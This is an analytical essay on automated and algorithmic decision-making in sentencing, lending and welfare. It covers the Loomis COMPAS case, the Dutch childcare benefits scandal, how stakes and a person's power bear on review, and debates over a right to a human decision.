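Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him a high risk on all three scales. The presentence report warned that the scores were not meant for deciding whether to imprison someone or for how long, but the prosecutor urged the judge to use them anyway. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision.

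Loomis made three arguments that the use of COMPAS had violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three in July 2016.

His first argument was that he couldn't check the score's accuracy because the formula was secret. The court replied that he had seen the same report as the judge and could correct the 21 answers it listed, such as the statement that he had been arrested 12 times. This reply is weak because even if he had shown that he had been arrested only 11 times, he couldn't have found out whether the correction would change his score, or whether the formula gave arrests too much weight.

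He also argued that a score based on other people's behaviour had denied him an individual sentence. The court agreed that letting a score decide the outcome might be a problem, but thought judges could use it alongside other information.

Finally, he objected that COMPAS took account of his sex. The court held that this made the tool more accurate, and ProPublica's figures give that some support. Broward County didn't use the version of COMPAS designed for women, and 47.5% of the women rated high risk there reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men, so the rating overstated women's risk relative to men's. But accuracy may not be enough to satisfy the constitution's guarantee of equal protection. In 1976, the US Supreme Court relied on that guarantee to strike down an Oklahoma law that set a higher minimum age for men than for women to buy weak beer, despite the statistics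 the state offered to justify it. Loomis hadn't made an equal protection claim, so the Wisconsin court didn't have to decide one.

The court limited how judges may use COMPAS. They may use it to divert low-risk people from prison and to set the conditions of supervision. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live in the community under supervision. Judges must also give other reasons that are enough on their own to support the sentence.

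These limits are hard to apply together. If the choice is between prison and probation, a judge who decides that a man can't be supervised safely is deciding to imprison him. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the rule by writing that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. Loomis's trial judge said afterwards that he would have passed the same sentence without the score, and the higher court accepted this. Nobody can check whether he was right, and a judge who had been influenced by the score might sincerely say the same. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, which makes his claim more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

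### Five warnings

The court also required every presentence report with a COMPAS score to carry these warnings:

- The developer has refused to disclose how the tool weighs facts or calculates scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
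- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet tested it on Wisconsin's population. Such tools need constant monitoring and updating.
- The developer intended the tool for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

The warnings are accurate, but a judge can't work out from them how to adjust a score. If she reads that COMPAS may overrate minority offenders, she has no data to decide whether to treat a black defendant's 8 as a 7 or a 5, and adjusting his sentence for his race would create a new problem. A 2017 comment in the *Harvard Law Review* objected that judges can't tell from the warnings how serious the criticisms are, and are poorly equipped to evaluate the tools themselves.

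Justice Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS had been "a significant problem". At the hearing, the justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers. The court had also refused Northpointe's offer to submit a brief. Abrahamson wanted trial judges to explain on the record the strengths and weaknesses of any tool they used. That would expose a judge who didn't understand the score, but judges would have to find out things that the state's highest court could not. Testing the tool on Wisconsin offenders before giving it to judges would have been a better safeguard. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017.

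Other states had taken different approaches by the time of the ruling. Kentucky required judges to consider the results of a risk and needs assessment, and Idaho required certain presentence reports to give reoffending rates for low-, moderate- and high-risk offenders. Indiana's Supreme Court had held in 2010 that scores should not determine the length of a sentence, but could help a judge decide how the offender would serve it.

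Pennsylvania's legislature had told its sentencing commission to produce its own tool, and the commission adopted one in 2019. The tool identifies defendants whose predicted risk is unusually low or high, and the commission advises judges to get more information about them before sentencing. This use is more modest than the one the prosecutor wanted in Loomis's case, and it suits a weak predictor better because the score prompts judges to learn more about the defendant and doesn't count as a reason for punishment.

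## How the stakes and the person's power change the answer

Many people are roughly right to think that a computer may decide small matters but a person should decide important ones. However, a decision can be important in several ways, and human reviewers make mistakes too. It also matters what people can do about a bad decision. A parent who loses a state benefit can't try another state the way a company that doesn't get a loan can try another bank.

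### What makes a decision high-stakes

Severity is how badly a mistake hurts the person. Reversibility is whether anyone can undo the decision, and duration is how long its effects last if nobody does. It also matters how far apart the two kinds of error are, since one may be much worse than the other, and whether the decision offers help or imposes harm. Here is roughly where five decisions fall:

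| Decision | Severity of a mistake | Can someone undo it? | Duration | Worse error for the person | Help or harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small loan | Usually low | Yes, by applying elsewhere | Months | Varies: no loan, or a debt she can't repay | Help, at a price |
| Mortgage | High | Partly, but the house may be gone | Years | Varies: no home, or losing one | Help, at a price |
| Tutoring offer | Low to moderate | Yes, while she is still at school | A term or a year | Missing a pupil who needs it | Help |
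| Final grade | High | Rarely, once universities fill their places | Years | A grade that is too low | Either, since it opens or closes doors |
| Prison term | Very high | Only the part not yet served | Years, and a record afterwards | Needless imprisonment, though others may suffer from a needless release | Harm |

These are judgements about typical cases. A small loan can matter a great deal to someone who needs it to repair the car she drives to work. Canada already requires federal agencies to grade automated decisions partly by how long their effects last and how easily they can be reversed.

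Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, argue that an institution needs a better justification for imposing a burden, such as detention, than for offering an opportunity, such as a university place. One reason is that people can decline an opportunity, such as tutoring they don't need, but not a prison sentence. They admit that the distinction isn't always clear. For example, a benefit that the state pays in advance helps the recipient at first but becomes a burden if the state asks for the money back.

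### What a review is worth

High stakes seem to call for a second look by a person. Whether the second look does any good depends on how many mistakes the reviewer corrects and how many she introduces:

value of review = *f* × *H* − *s* × *h* − *K*

Here *f* is the number of wrong decisions she fixes, *H* is the harm each would have done, *s* is the number of sound decisions she spoils, *h* is the harm from each of those, and *K* is the cost of the review.

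Suppose an institution refuses 1,000 people, and 100 of the refusals are wrong. A reviewer goes through all the files and corrects 40 of the wrong refusals, but she also reverses 45 of the 900 correct ones. If both kinds of error do the same harm, her review makes things slightly worse, because it removes 40 errors and adds 45. If a wrongful refusal is three times as bad as a wrongful approval, the review prevents net harm equal to 3 × 40 − 45 = 75 wrongful approvals. If each wrongful approval costs 1,000, the gain is 75,000, so the review is worth doing if it costs less than 75 per file.

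Before counting her cost, this reviewer does as much good as harm when a wrongful refusal is 1.125 times (45/40) as bad as a wrongful approval. She lowers the number of correct decisions from 900 to 895 whatever that ratio is, so an institution that judged her only by accuracy would dismiss her even when she was doing a lot of good.

Higher stakes alone don't make a review worthwhile. If both kinds of error become a hundred times as bad, *f* × *H* and *s* × *h* both grow a hundredfold, so whichever was larger is still larger. The only change is that the cost of the review matters less. A reviewer who does slight harm when deciding small loans would therefore do serious harm when deciding prison sentences, if her error rates and the ratio of harms were the same. The answer can change if one kind of error becomes worse relative to the other, or if the reviewer is better.

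It also helps to choose which files she sees. Suppose that 60 of the 100 wrong refusals are among the 300 people closest to the threshold, and that she corrects 40% of wrong refusals and spoils 5% of sound ones wherever she looks. The gains below are in units of one wrongful approval, before her cost:

| Files reviewed | Corrected | Spoiled | Gain if the harms are equal | Gain if a wrongful refusal is 3 times as bad | Gain if it is 10 times as bad |
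|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 40 | 45 | −5 | 75 | 355 |
| The 300 borderline ones | 24 | 12 | 12 | 60 | 228 |

If both kinds of error do equal harm, reviewing only the borderline cases turns a loss into a gain. If a wrongful refusal does three times as much harm as the opposite error, reviewing the other 700 files adds only 15 to the gain, which may not justify reading them. If it does ten times as much harm, reviewing them adds 127. The case for reviewing even people with very poor scores therefore grows stronger as wrongful refusals become more harmful.

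Institutions often leave this sorting to the people they refuse by reviewing only the cases of those who appeal. This can work well if people who know they are creditworthy, or innocent, are the most likely to appeal. But suppose that 50 of the 100 wrongly refused people have the time and confidence to appeal, and 40 of them do, while only ten of the other 50 appeal. A reviewer who corrects 40% of the wrong refusals in each group will correct 16 in the first and four in the second. The formula includes all 20 corrections but doesn't show that most go to people with the time and confidence to appeal.

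### Exit, reasons, appeal and representation

An affected person's power is her practical ability to refuse the process or go elsewhere, learn the reasons for a decision, appeal it, and have someone competent argue her case. Having one of these can partly make up for lacking another. A borrower with ten lenders to choose from hardly needs an appeal, but a defendant can't choose another court, so she needs reasons, an appeal and a competent advocate.

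Wang and colleagues argue that the less choice people have, the more scrutiny a decision-maker should face. They generally expect more of governments than of private firms, but note that some firms are just as hard to avoid. Private organisations run the SAT and GRE, for example, and university applicants usually have no alternative to these tests.

In her 2018 book *Automating Inequality*, the political scientist Virginia Eubanks described people with very little power. In 2006, Indiana hired IBM and other contractors to run applications for food stamps, health cover and cash benefits. Online forms and call centres replaced local caseworkers who knew the families they dealt with. An applicant who missed a call or left out a signature could lose her benefits for "failure to cooperate". Over three years the state turned down more than a million applications, 54% more than in the previous three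 years. Omega Young lost her health cover because she missed an appointment while in hospital with cancer, and she won her appeal the day after she died.

Not all of those million refusals were wrong, and the figures don't show how many were. The system also made no predictions, as Wang and colleagues point out, so banning predictive models would not have helped Young. She needed quick access to someone with the authority to accept that being in hospital was a good reason to miss an appointment.

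Eubanks also examined a tool that does predict, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a Pennsylvania county uses to help decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. Much of its data comes from public services, and Wang and colleagues note that this data leaves out families who pay for therapy through private insurance. A poor mother therefore adds to her file when she asks the state for help, but a richer mother can get private help for the same problem without adding to hers. Eubanks objects that the tool treats signs of poverty as signs of bad parenting.

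### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government pays parents an allowance towards registered childcare. It pays in advance and checks later, so a parent who fails a check can owe a large sum that she has already spent. From 2011, the tax office's benefits department focused more and more on fraud, especially after a gang brought people from Bulgaria to claim benefits in their names. The department wrongly treated many parents as fraudsters and demanded thousands of euros back.

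In July 2020 the country's data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, which describes a risk model that used applicants' nationality when automatically selecting applications for staff to examine. The authority found this use of nationality discriminatory, and also unlawful because the department could have used less intrusive data. It reached the same conclusions about the use of nationality in searches for organised fraud. The department had also kept records of Dutch applicants' second nationalities, which it didn't need. It still held these records on more than 1.4 million people in May 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020).

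In an online summary of their paper, Wang and colleagues write that an algorithm wrongly accused 30,000 parents of fraud, which goes further than the authority's finding about the model. The model chose whom to check, and officials and the courts decided what happened next. DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of 'discrimination' after childcare benefits scandal* (2021) quotes Bert Marseille, a professor of public administration, who objected that a parent who couldn't justify 10 euros might have to repay 10,000. Parents could appeal, but the highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing approach for years. It didn't start considering whether repayments were proportionate until 2019, according to Verfassungsblog (2021), a site on constitutional law.

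The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later compared how often parents of Dutch and foreign descent had come under suspicion. According to its results, published by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, the odds that the risk model selected a parent of foreign descent in 2014 were 8.4 times the odds for a parent of Dutch descent. Odds are the chance of being selected divided by the chance of not being selected, so if the model had picked 1% of parents of Dutch descent, it would have picked about 7.8% of parents of foreign descent.

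The ratio was even higher, 16.1, for investigations by a special anti-fraud team, whose staff had looked up applicants' nationalities. It was 7.0 for findings of intent or gross negligence, which the Institute had to collect from civil servants' handwritten or typed case notes. These comparisons don't adjust for differences such as income or the size of the allowance, so they can't show how much of each gap was due to prejudice. But they give no reason to think parents would have been safe if officials had chosen every case themselves.

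The parents had almost no power. They couldn't get the allowance from anyone else. They had little chance of learning that nationality counted against them, since even the regulator got a wrong answer when it asked. In 2017 the tax office told the regulator that it did not use nationality to select people for checks, and the head of the benefits department did not concede until April 2019 that the tax office's statements had been incorrect or incomplete. An appeal was of little use while the courts agreed with the tax office.

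A parliamentary inquiry called the result an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned in January 2021. That November, the authority fined the finance minister 2.75 million euros in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021). An advisory body to the Council of Europe found serious, systemic failures involving all branches of government, but concluded that the rule of law had eventually worked (Council of Europe's *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (2021)). By then, some families had spent years in debt. In its annual report for 2023, the authority complained that "very little has changed" in the government's use of algorithms, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

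### When everyone uses the same model

A shared model, such as SCHUFA's single score, can undermine the freedom to go elsewhere. Suppose that 1,000 creditworthy people each apply to five lenders, and each lender wrongly refuses 10% of them, making 500 wrongful refusals in total. If the lenders' mistakes are independent, about 410 people get at least one refusal, but practically nobody gets five. If all five lenders use the same score, each can be as accurate as before, but the 500 refusals fall on the same 100 people, who can't borrow from any of them.

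In their 2022 paper *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that a single firm with an arbitrary rule doesn't usually wrong the people it turns away, since they can apply to firms with different rules. But if many firms use the same model, or different models that learned from the same data, an arbitrary quirk can exclude someone from a large part of economic life. They discuss adding some randomness to the decisions as one remedy, so that the same people are less likely to be refused everywhere. However, a lender that randomises will refuse some people it expected to be profitable, so it has little reason to randomise voluntarily.

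Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that firms can themselves be worse off when they share an algorithm. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, and one firm chooses first. If both use the same algorithm's ranking, the second firm hires the next person on it, even if the ranking is mistaken. If the second firm uses its own judgement, it may spot somebody the ranking underrated. But the algorithm is more accurate than either firm's own judgement, so each firm can still be better off using it whatever the other does. Both then adopt it, and the people they hire can be worse on average than if neither had.

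Real lenders fall between these extremes because they add their own data and set their own thresholds. Human decision-makers can also all make the same mistake. If every loan officer in town distrusts the same accent, an applicant who has it will also get five refusals.

### Scoring the powerful

Institutions usually score defendants, borrowers and benefit claimants, who have little say in it. In 2020, Chelsea Barabas and colleagues instead built a risk assessment that scored judges. It estimated the risk that a judge would violate the US Constitution by setting unaffordable bail without due process. They called this outcome "failure to adhere", after the "failure to appear" that courts predict for defendants. They meant the tool as a provocation and didn't want courts to use it. A judge who thinks it unfair to reduce her work to a number based on other judges' records should understand why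 a defendant might object to being scored in a similar way.

A French law of March 2019 forbids anyone to reuse the names of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict how they do their jobs. The maximum penalty is five years in prison. The Constitutional Council upheld the ban, reasoning that profiles of judges could lead people to pressure them or seek out a favourable court.

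Those are real dangers, and judges need independence in a way that borrowers don't. But the ban also protects judges from research that the people they judge could use. Researchers found the huge differences between American asylum judges, for instance, by comparing individual judges' decisions. Doing this with French judges' names could be a crime, while the court that sentences a defendant can still see his record.

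### Human discretion also fails the weak

People with little money or status often do badly when officials have discretion, because they are less likely to know the right person, fill in a form persuasively or complain. A human decision-maker is therefore not always the better choice for vulnerable people.

In 2020 the American government guaranteed emergency loans that small businesses applied for through banks and other lenders. Sabrina Howell and colleagues found that when small banks automated their processing, they made more of these loans to black-owned businesses. Better predictions of repayment are unlikely to explain this, since the government bore the risk of default. Automation probably helped by giving staff fewer opportunities to turn people away.

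David Card and Laura Giuliano found something similar in a large Florida school district that had relied on parents and teachers to nominate pupils for gifted programmes. When the district began to test every second-grader, the share of poor, black and Hispanic pupils who got in rose considerably, although the entry standard stayed the same, because adults had been overlooking children who qualified.

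In both cases a standard process gave people an opportunity, and nobody lost anything because of a low prediction. That kind of automation is the easiest to defend, and it is very different from what happened in Indiana. Delay also hurts poor people more, because they are less able to wait. A careful human decision that comes a year late may be worse for a family than a hasty one made today. *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022), a Regulatory Review essay by the legal scholars Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai, mentions a backlog of as many as 35 million American tax returns, which the government planned to tackle partly by hiring up to 10,000 people.

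### Illegitimate by default?

Wang and colleagues go well beyond asking for care with high-stakes predictions. They use the term "predictive optimisation" for systems that use machine learning to predict people's futures and then make decisions about those people on the basis of the predictions. They argue that every such system should count as illegitimate until whoever builds or uses it shows otherwise. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and found 47 possible examples. They then chose eight consequential ones, including COMPAS and the Allegheny tool, and checked them for seven flaws:

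- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A judge who sets a high bail because a defendant looks risky may make him more likely to reoffend.
- The target may not be what the institution cares about. A salesman's figures don't include how he treats his colleagues.
- The people being scored may differ from those in the data. In some places that use the Public Safety Assessment, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the tool's original data, so courts there detain too many people.
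- Social outcomes are hard to predict, and sellers may exaggerate their success. (An example from medicine is a tool for predicting sepsis, for which the company Epic claimed an AUC of at least 0.76. An outside study found 0.63.)
- Technical fixes can't remove the differences in error rates between groups with different base rates.
- Proper explanations and appeals are expensive, which uses up the savings that made automation attractive.
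- People change their behaviour to get a better score. COMPAS asks defendants whether some people "must be treated roughly", and most can guess which answer to give.

The first flaw matters most in deciding whether to predict at all. Kleinberg and colleagues had argued that some policy problems are like deciding whether to carry an umbrella, where a forecast is enough because the umbrella doesn't affect the rain. Wang and colleagues say they have found no such case among decisions about people. Bail comes fairly close because so much of the decision depends on risk, but a forecast that a defendant will miss his hearing doesn't show whether a text reminder would get him there.

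The paper reports at least some evidence of every flaw in every system, 56 findings in all. But the evidence is partial or circumstantial in more than half of them, including every finding about a life insurance tool. Wang and colleagues reply that developers' secrecy is often the reason. That complaint is fair, but secrecy doesn't show that a flaw is present. The researchers also selected prominent systems and drew the list of flaws from past controversies, which may have made the pattern look more uniform.

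A deeper problem is that human decision-makers share many of these flaws. Judges can't foresee the future either, loan officers also aim at the wrong target, and the proof about unequal error rates applies to any estimate of risk. Wang and colleagues argue that predictive systems don't deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that their sellers promise. But a tool can fall short of those promises and still be better than what it replaces.

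### Compared with what?

In *Governing by Algorithm*, Sunstein (2022) argues that algorithms remove "noise", the unwanted variation that leads two officials to treat the same case differently, and can reduce bias. He accepts that they can also perpetuate discrimination if their data or targets reflect it.

Sunstein's favourite evidence is the New York bail study. In *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms*, a lecture published on the Blog of the APA in 2023, he says that judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%. Of those released, 56.3% failed to appear and 62.7% were arrested again. He also cites research in which judges were more likely to release defendants who looked well groomed in their police photographs, even after the researchers adjusted for race and other characteristics. These are serious failings, and a judge probably wouldn't notice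 them in herself. But the lecture leaves out some of the reasons for caution given earlier, such as the fact that the algorithm's gains were simulated. Sunstein does concede that algorithms "do not know what will happen in individual cases".

Coglianese and Lai, in *Algorithm v. Algorithm* (2022), describe human institutions as algorithms too, made up of brains and procedures that are complex, opaque and prone to bias. They ask whether human or machine algorithms work better at a given task. In *Assessing Automated Administration* (2022), they discuss the failed Bay of Pigs invasion and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, though they don't claim that AI would have prevented either. These examples don't help much, because both involved one-off decisions by groups, which are quite unlike routine decisions on benefit claims. Coglianese and Lai's evidence that decisions on disability benefits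 vary markedly from one official to another is more relevant.

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2024) consider this argument far too optimistic for decisions about people. At the least, evidence that humans are bad at a task isn't evidence that a particular tool is good at it. For example, *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target* (2026) cites a study in which large language models generally did worse at predicting reoffending than the alternatives tested, including traditional models and people.

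The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Coglianese and Lai want agencies to have clear goals, relevant and up-to-date data, and proof that the system improves on current practice. These requirements already put much of the burden on the agency. Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system might be legitimate if every alternative would do serious harm, but the alternatives they consider go beyond an unaided official. A university could draw lots among applicants who meet a minimum standard, and a court could help defendants attend their hearings. A predictive tool may improve on the old procedure and still be worse than one of these alternatives.

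For cases where nobody has good evidence, Coston and Kawakami (2022) offer a middle course in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*. They propose questions that an institution should work through before it builds anything, including whether the available data can measure what it cares about. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives a reason for making the institution answer, which is that a person may have no way to disprove an unsupported inference about herself. If an employer reads a low score as a sign of dishonesty, for instance, the employer should have to show that the score measures honesty.

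The Dutch case supports this. The tax office had the data, and outsiders couldn't test its methods without its cooperation. The Institute for Human Rights waited about five months for its first figures, even though it had far more leverage than any parent. The burden should also be heavier where people can't leave and mistakes are hard to undo. A bank might reasonably try a new model on small loans while it collects evidence, since most people it wrongly refuses can borrow elsewhere, but a court that did the same with defendants would be jailing some of them to find out whether the model worked.

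But if only predictive tools had to be justified, the old way of deciding would stay in place untested. Indiana's rules and New York's bail judges also needed justifying. If a court must show that its software predicts well before using it to jail people, it should also have to show how well its judges predict without it.

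## The case for individualised human judgement

Many people would want a judge to pass sentence even if a court could prove that its software predicts reoffending better than its judges do. Some think a sentence should depend on more than a prediction, and others think a defendant is entitled to have a person consider his individual case.

Individualised judgement means making a decision based on the particular person's circumstances, including facts that no system recorded. An official who signs whatever the computer recommends isn't doing this, and software might one day do it quite well. So an argument for individual attention is not automatically an argument for having a human decide.

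### What a person deserves

A risk score can't settle a criminal sentence, however accurate it is, because the sentence should depend partly on what the offender deserves for what he has already done. Solove and Matsumi add that although there is a correct answer to whether someone is guilty, there may be none to how long he should spend in prison, because that depends on one's theory of punishment. They also worry about facts that are hard to turn into numbers. Databases record what people did but often leave out their reasons. For example, a file may show that a woman missed three loan payments, but not that she was nursing her dying husband.

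This argument rules out sentencing by forecast alone, but it doesn't show that a person must pass sentence. A legislature could write a table of punishments for each offence and degree of blame, and a computer could apply it. But somebody would still have to assess how much a burglar was to blame if, for instance, his brother had threatened him. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, doubts that people are generally entitled to a human decision-maker, but accepts that machines are unsuited to decisions with a moral component.

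### Being treated as an individual

In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made death the automatic sentence for first-degree murder. James Woodson had waited in a car as a lookout during a robbery in which a shop cashier was killed. He said one of the robbers had hit him and threatened to kill him if he didn't come along. Once the jury had convicted him, nobody could weigh any of this before sentencing him to death.

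North Carolina made the death sentence automatic for first-degree murder after the US Supreme Court objected in 1972 to the haphazard way in which juries chose who would die. The new law was consistent, but it treated very different offenders alike, and the court struck it down in 1976. The ruling relied on the severity and finality of death, and in 1991 the court declined to extend it to a mandatory life sentence without parole.

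A more general argument is that people shape their lives by their choices, so a decision that will seriously harm someone should respond to her choices. A statistic about similar people may not reflect them. The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson thinks that treating someone as an individual means giving weight to evidence of how she has used her freedom, when that evidence is relevant and reasonably available. Renée Jorgensen, writing about criminal law, thinks people should be able to foresee which facts will count against them and avoid them through their choices. On her view, a court could count a man's convictions against him, but not his postcode.

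Huq uses an example about a laptop to show why this might matter. The laptop's screen is blue 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes it is blue now because it usually is, and a friend believes it is blue because she is looking at it. If they are wrong, the owner was unlucky, but the friend may have a problem with her eyesight. Her evidence depends on the screen's actual colour, while the owner's depends only on how often it is blue.

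Suppose 90% of a gang's members carry knives, and a court punishes every member on that basis. A member who leaves his knife at home gets the same punishment, so the law gives him no reason to leave it there. Huq thinks this is a problem when a court decides what somebody has done, but sees no similar objection to using statistics for predictions, such as at a bail hearing.

Frederick Schauer argued in his 2003 book *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* that all judgement generalises. Even a judge who believes an eyewitness relies on a general view of how reliable eyewitnesses are. Software may also consider more facts about someone than a busy official does. The computer scientist Reuben Binns argues that more facts are not enough for individual justice, because a model still treats everyone with the same recorded facts alike. Deciding a case on its own merits may require a person who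 can look beyond those facts.

Schauer's reply shows that using group rates is not always disrespectful. It is less effective against Eidelson and Jorgensen, whose arguments concern which facts a decision uses. But their principles apply to human judges too, so a formula that used only convictions would satisfy Jorgensen better than a judge influenced by a defendant's haircut.

### People the rule doesn't fit

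In *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, Cen and Raghavan (2022) argue that an institution shouldn't presume that its rule suits the person it is deciding about. A rule that works well on average is still wrong about some people, who are exceptions through no fault of their own. Nobody can identify all of them in advance. If an institution could, it would correct the rule.

How carefully an institution must judge someone depends on how much the decision could harm them. If the potential harm is small, a cursory check may be enough. If it is large, the institution should treat them as an exception to the rule until it is sufficiently confident that they aren't one, without requiring them to prove that the rule is wrong in their case.

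Cen and Raghavan want institutions to consider uncertainty as well as harm. For example, a lender might estimate that two applicants each have a 20% risk of default. The first estimate is based on 1,000 similar borrowers, 200 of whom defaulted, so its 95% confidence interval is about 18% to 23%. The second is based on only five, one of whom defaulted, so its interval is from less than 1% to about 72%. The second estimate is little better than a guess, but a loan officer who sees only the scores can't tell the two apart.

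Exceptions have several causes, and most of them don't require a human to decide. People like the applicant may be rare in the data, the model may be too simple, or the tool may come from a country where people behave differently. An analyst can deal with these problems by collecting more data, fitting a better model or not using the tool. The remaining cause is a fact missing from the record. Cen and Raghavan give the example of a computer science department that looks only at applicants' degree subjects and grades, and so overlooks people with relevant work experience. The obvious remedy is to ask applicants about their experience.

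The presumption that a person is an exception is harder to defend when both kinds of error hurt someone. A court that presumes this of a violent man shifts the risk of error from him to his neighbours. Officials may also see exceptions where there are none, which is why Meehl wanted somebody to count how often their judgements were right.

### A judge who could stand in the dock

The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued in 2019 that accuracy wouldn't be enough to justify a machine judge. They think that in a democracy, those who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgement. A juror who convicts a neighbour could one day be the defendant. Nobody can put software on trial, so in their view it shouldn't convict or sentence anyone, even if it makes fewer mistakes than people do.

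This argument depends on the judge and the defendant being equals under the law, so that a judge who commits burglary can go to prison for it. In practice, a federal judge is very unlikely to face trial for burglary, and French judges even have legal protection against the kind of profiling that defendants face. The possibility of being tried hasn't stopped judges from being harsh either, but the argument doesn't require them to be sympathetic. Because it rests on legal equality, it is one of the few arguments for human judgement that better software wouldn't weaken. It has much less force for loans or school places, because a bank that refuses an applicant isn't condemning her on behalf of her fellow citizens.

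### Being heard, and having someone answer

Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who couldn't get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her in error. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it.

Her case suggests an argument for a hearing. People often know facts that their files omit or get wrong, and they can contribute them only if someone has to listen. A second argument is that somebody should be answerable for the result. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* warns that software can make a decision seem to come from nobody, and that people may find it easier to dispute a decision when they can identify who made it. It also rejects the excuse that human minds are "black boxes" too. Institutions require officials to give reasons precisely because human thinking is hidden and prone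 to error.

A hearing before a human judge can still fail. Over about twenty years, British courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud based on data from faulty software. English law presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. The postmasters needed access to evidence about the software, and a judge willing to doubt the software.

A human can also sign a decision without judging the case. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses Nevada's plan for disputes over unemployment benefits, in which an AI system analyses the hearing transcript and other evidence and recommends a decision, which a human referee then signs or revises. The aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes, which is barely enough to read a transcript. If the referee disagrees with the system, the agency investigates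 the discrepancy, so agreeing is also less trouble. The claimant would still get a hearing and a decision signed by a named official, but that official might not have considered what she said.

### Huq's case for better machines

Huq doesn't think that Taylor's case justifies a right to a human decision. People choose every model's target and data, so if the right is to mean anything, it must mean that a person looks at a case after the machine has classified it. His argument is about decisions that governments make in large numbers, with enough past data for good predictions, such as those on bail and welfare. He thinks machines usually make fewer errors than people in such work, so adding a human reviewer could increase the number of mistakes. He also gives several reasons to doubt that hearings would help:

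- People with bad cases will appeal too. Huq imagines honest "Catherine Taylors" alongside scheming "Elizabeth Taylors", and doubts that a reviewer could easily tell them apart. A benefit that goes to an Elizabeth may not be available for someone who needs it.
- The law often fixes in advance which facts matter. If a benefit depends only on income and family size, nothing else that an applicant says can change the result.
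- If a model lacks an important fact, adding it helps everybody. Correcting the decisions of those who complain helps only them, and may delay the repair.
- An applicant may want mercy rather than a more accurate decision, but nobody has a right to mercy.

Huq questions whether a human hearing is more dignified than an automated decision, since an official may rank people hastily, dislike them, or discuss their failings in front of others. Some users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. Huq also points out that courts often give no reasons, for instance when the US Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal.

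He is more sympathetic to the worry that machine learning gives too much power to governments and large companies. But he doubts that individuals could correct this by each demanding a human decision. He also accepts that human judges can help the law develop, which may be a reason to keep them in some roles without giving everyone a right to one.

Huq's main example is federal sentencing. He treats the federal sentencing guidelines as a very simple algorithm, which the US Supreme Court made advisory instead of binding in 2005. Differences between judges then grew sharply, and one study found that a defendant could get six months longer just because his case went to a harsh judge. Some studies also found larger racial gaps. These findings show that discretion can produce unequal treatment, but they don't show that the old sentences were right, because a rule can be consistent and still give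 everyone an excessive sentence.

Huq would prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", using the term more broadly than statisticians do. The tool should avoid flawed training data, meet the industry's common performance standards, and respect due process, privacy and equality, although he says that others still need to work out what the last three require. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may fade in time. Even if it does, that wouldn't show whether the preference had been justified.

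Huq argues persuasively that a general right to a human decision could make many decisions worse. His answer to Taylor's case is weaker. He says that a mistake isn't necessarily a wrong, since criminal courts also accept that some convictions will be mistaken. But courts accept this because they can't tell in advance which convictions those will be. A convicted man who finds new evidence can ask a court to consider it, and the court doesn't refuse on the grounds that its verdicts are accurate on average. A better model wouldn't have helped Taylor either if it had received the same wrong information about her. She needed somebody to correct her record, which is a much smaller demand than having a human decide every case.

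### The luck of the model and the luck of the judge

Two equally accurate models can disagree about the same person. Suppose each is right about 800 of 1,000 defendants, and both are wrong about the same 120. Each is then wrong about another 80 people whom the other gets right, so they disagree about 160 people. Whether those people go to jail may depend on which model the court bought. In 2020, Charles Marx and colleagues found similar disagreement in the Broward County data, where a model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave different predictions for more than 17% of the people.

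A court that uses one of these models will treat people with the same recorded facts consistently, but its choice of model is still arbitrary. If a burden is serious, there should be a reason why one person bears it and another doesn't, and the fact that the court happened to use a particular model is a weak one.

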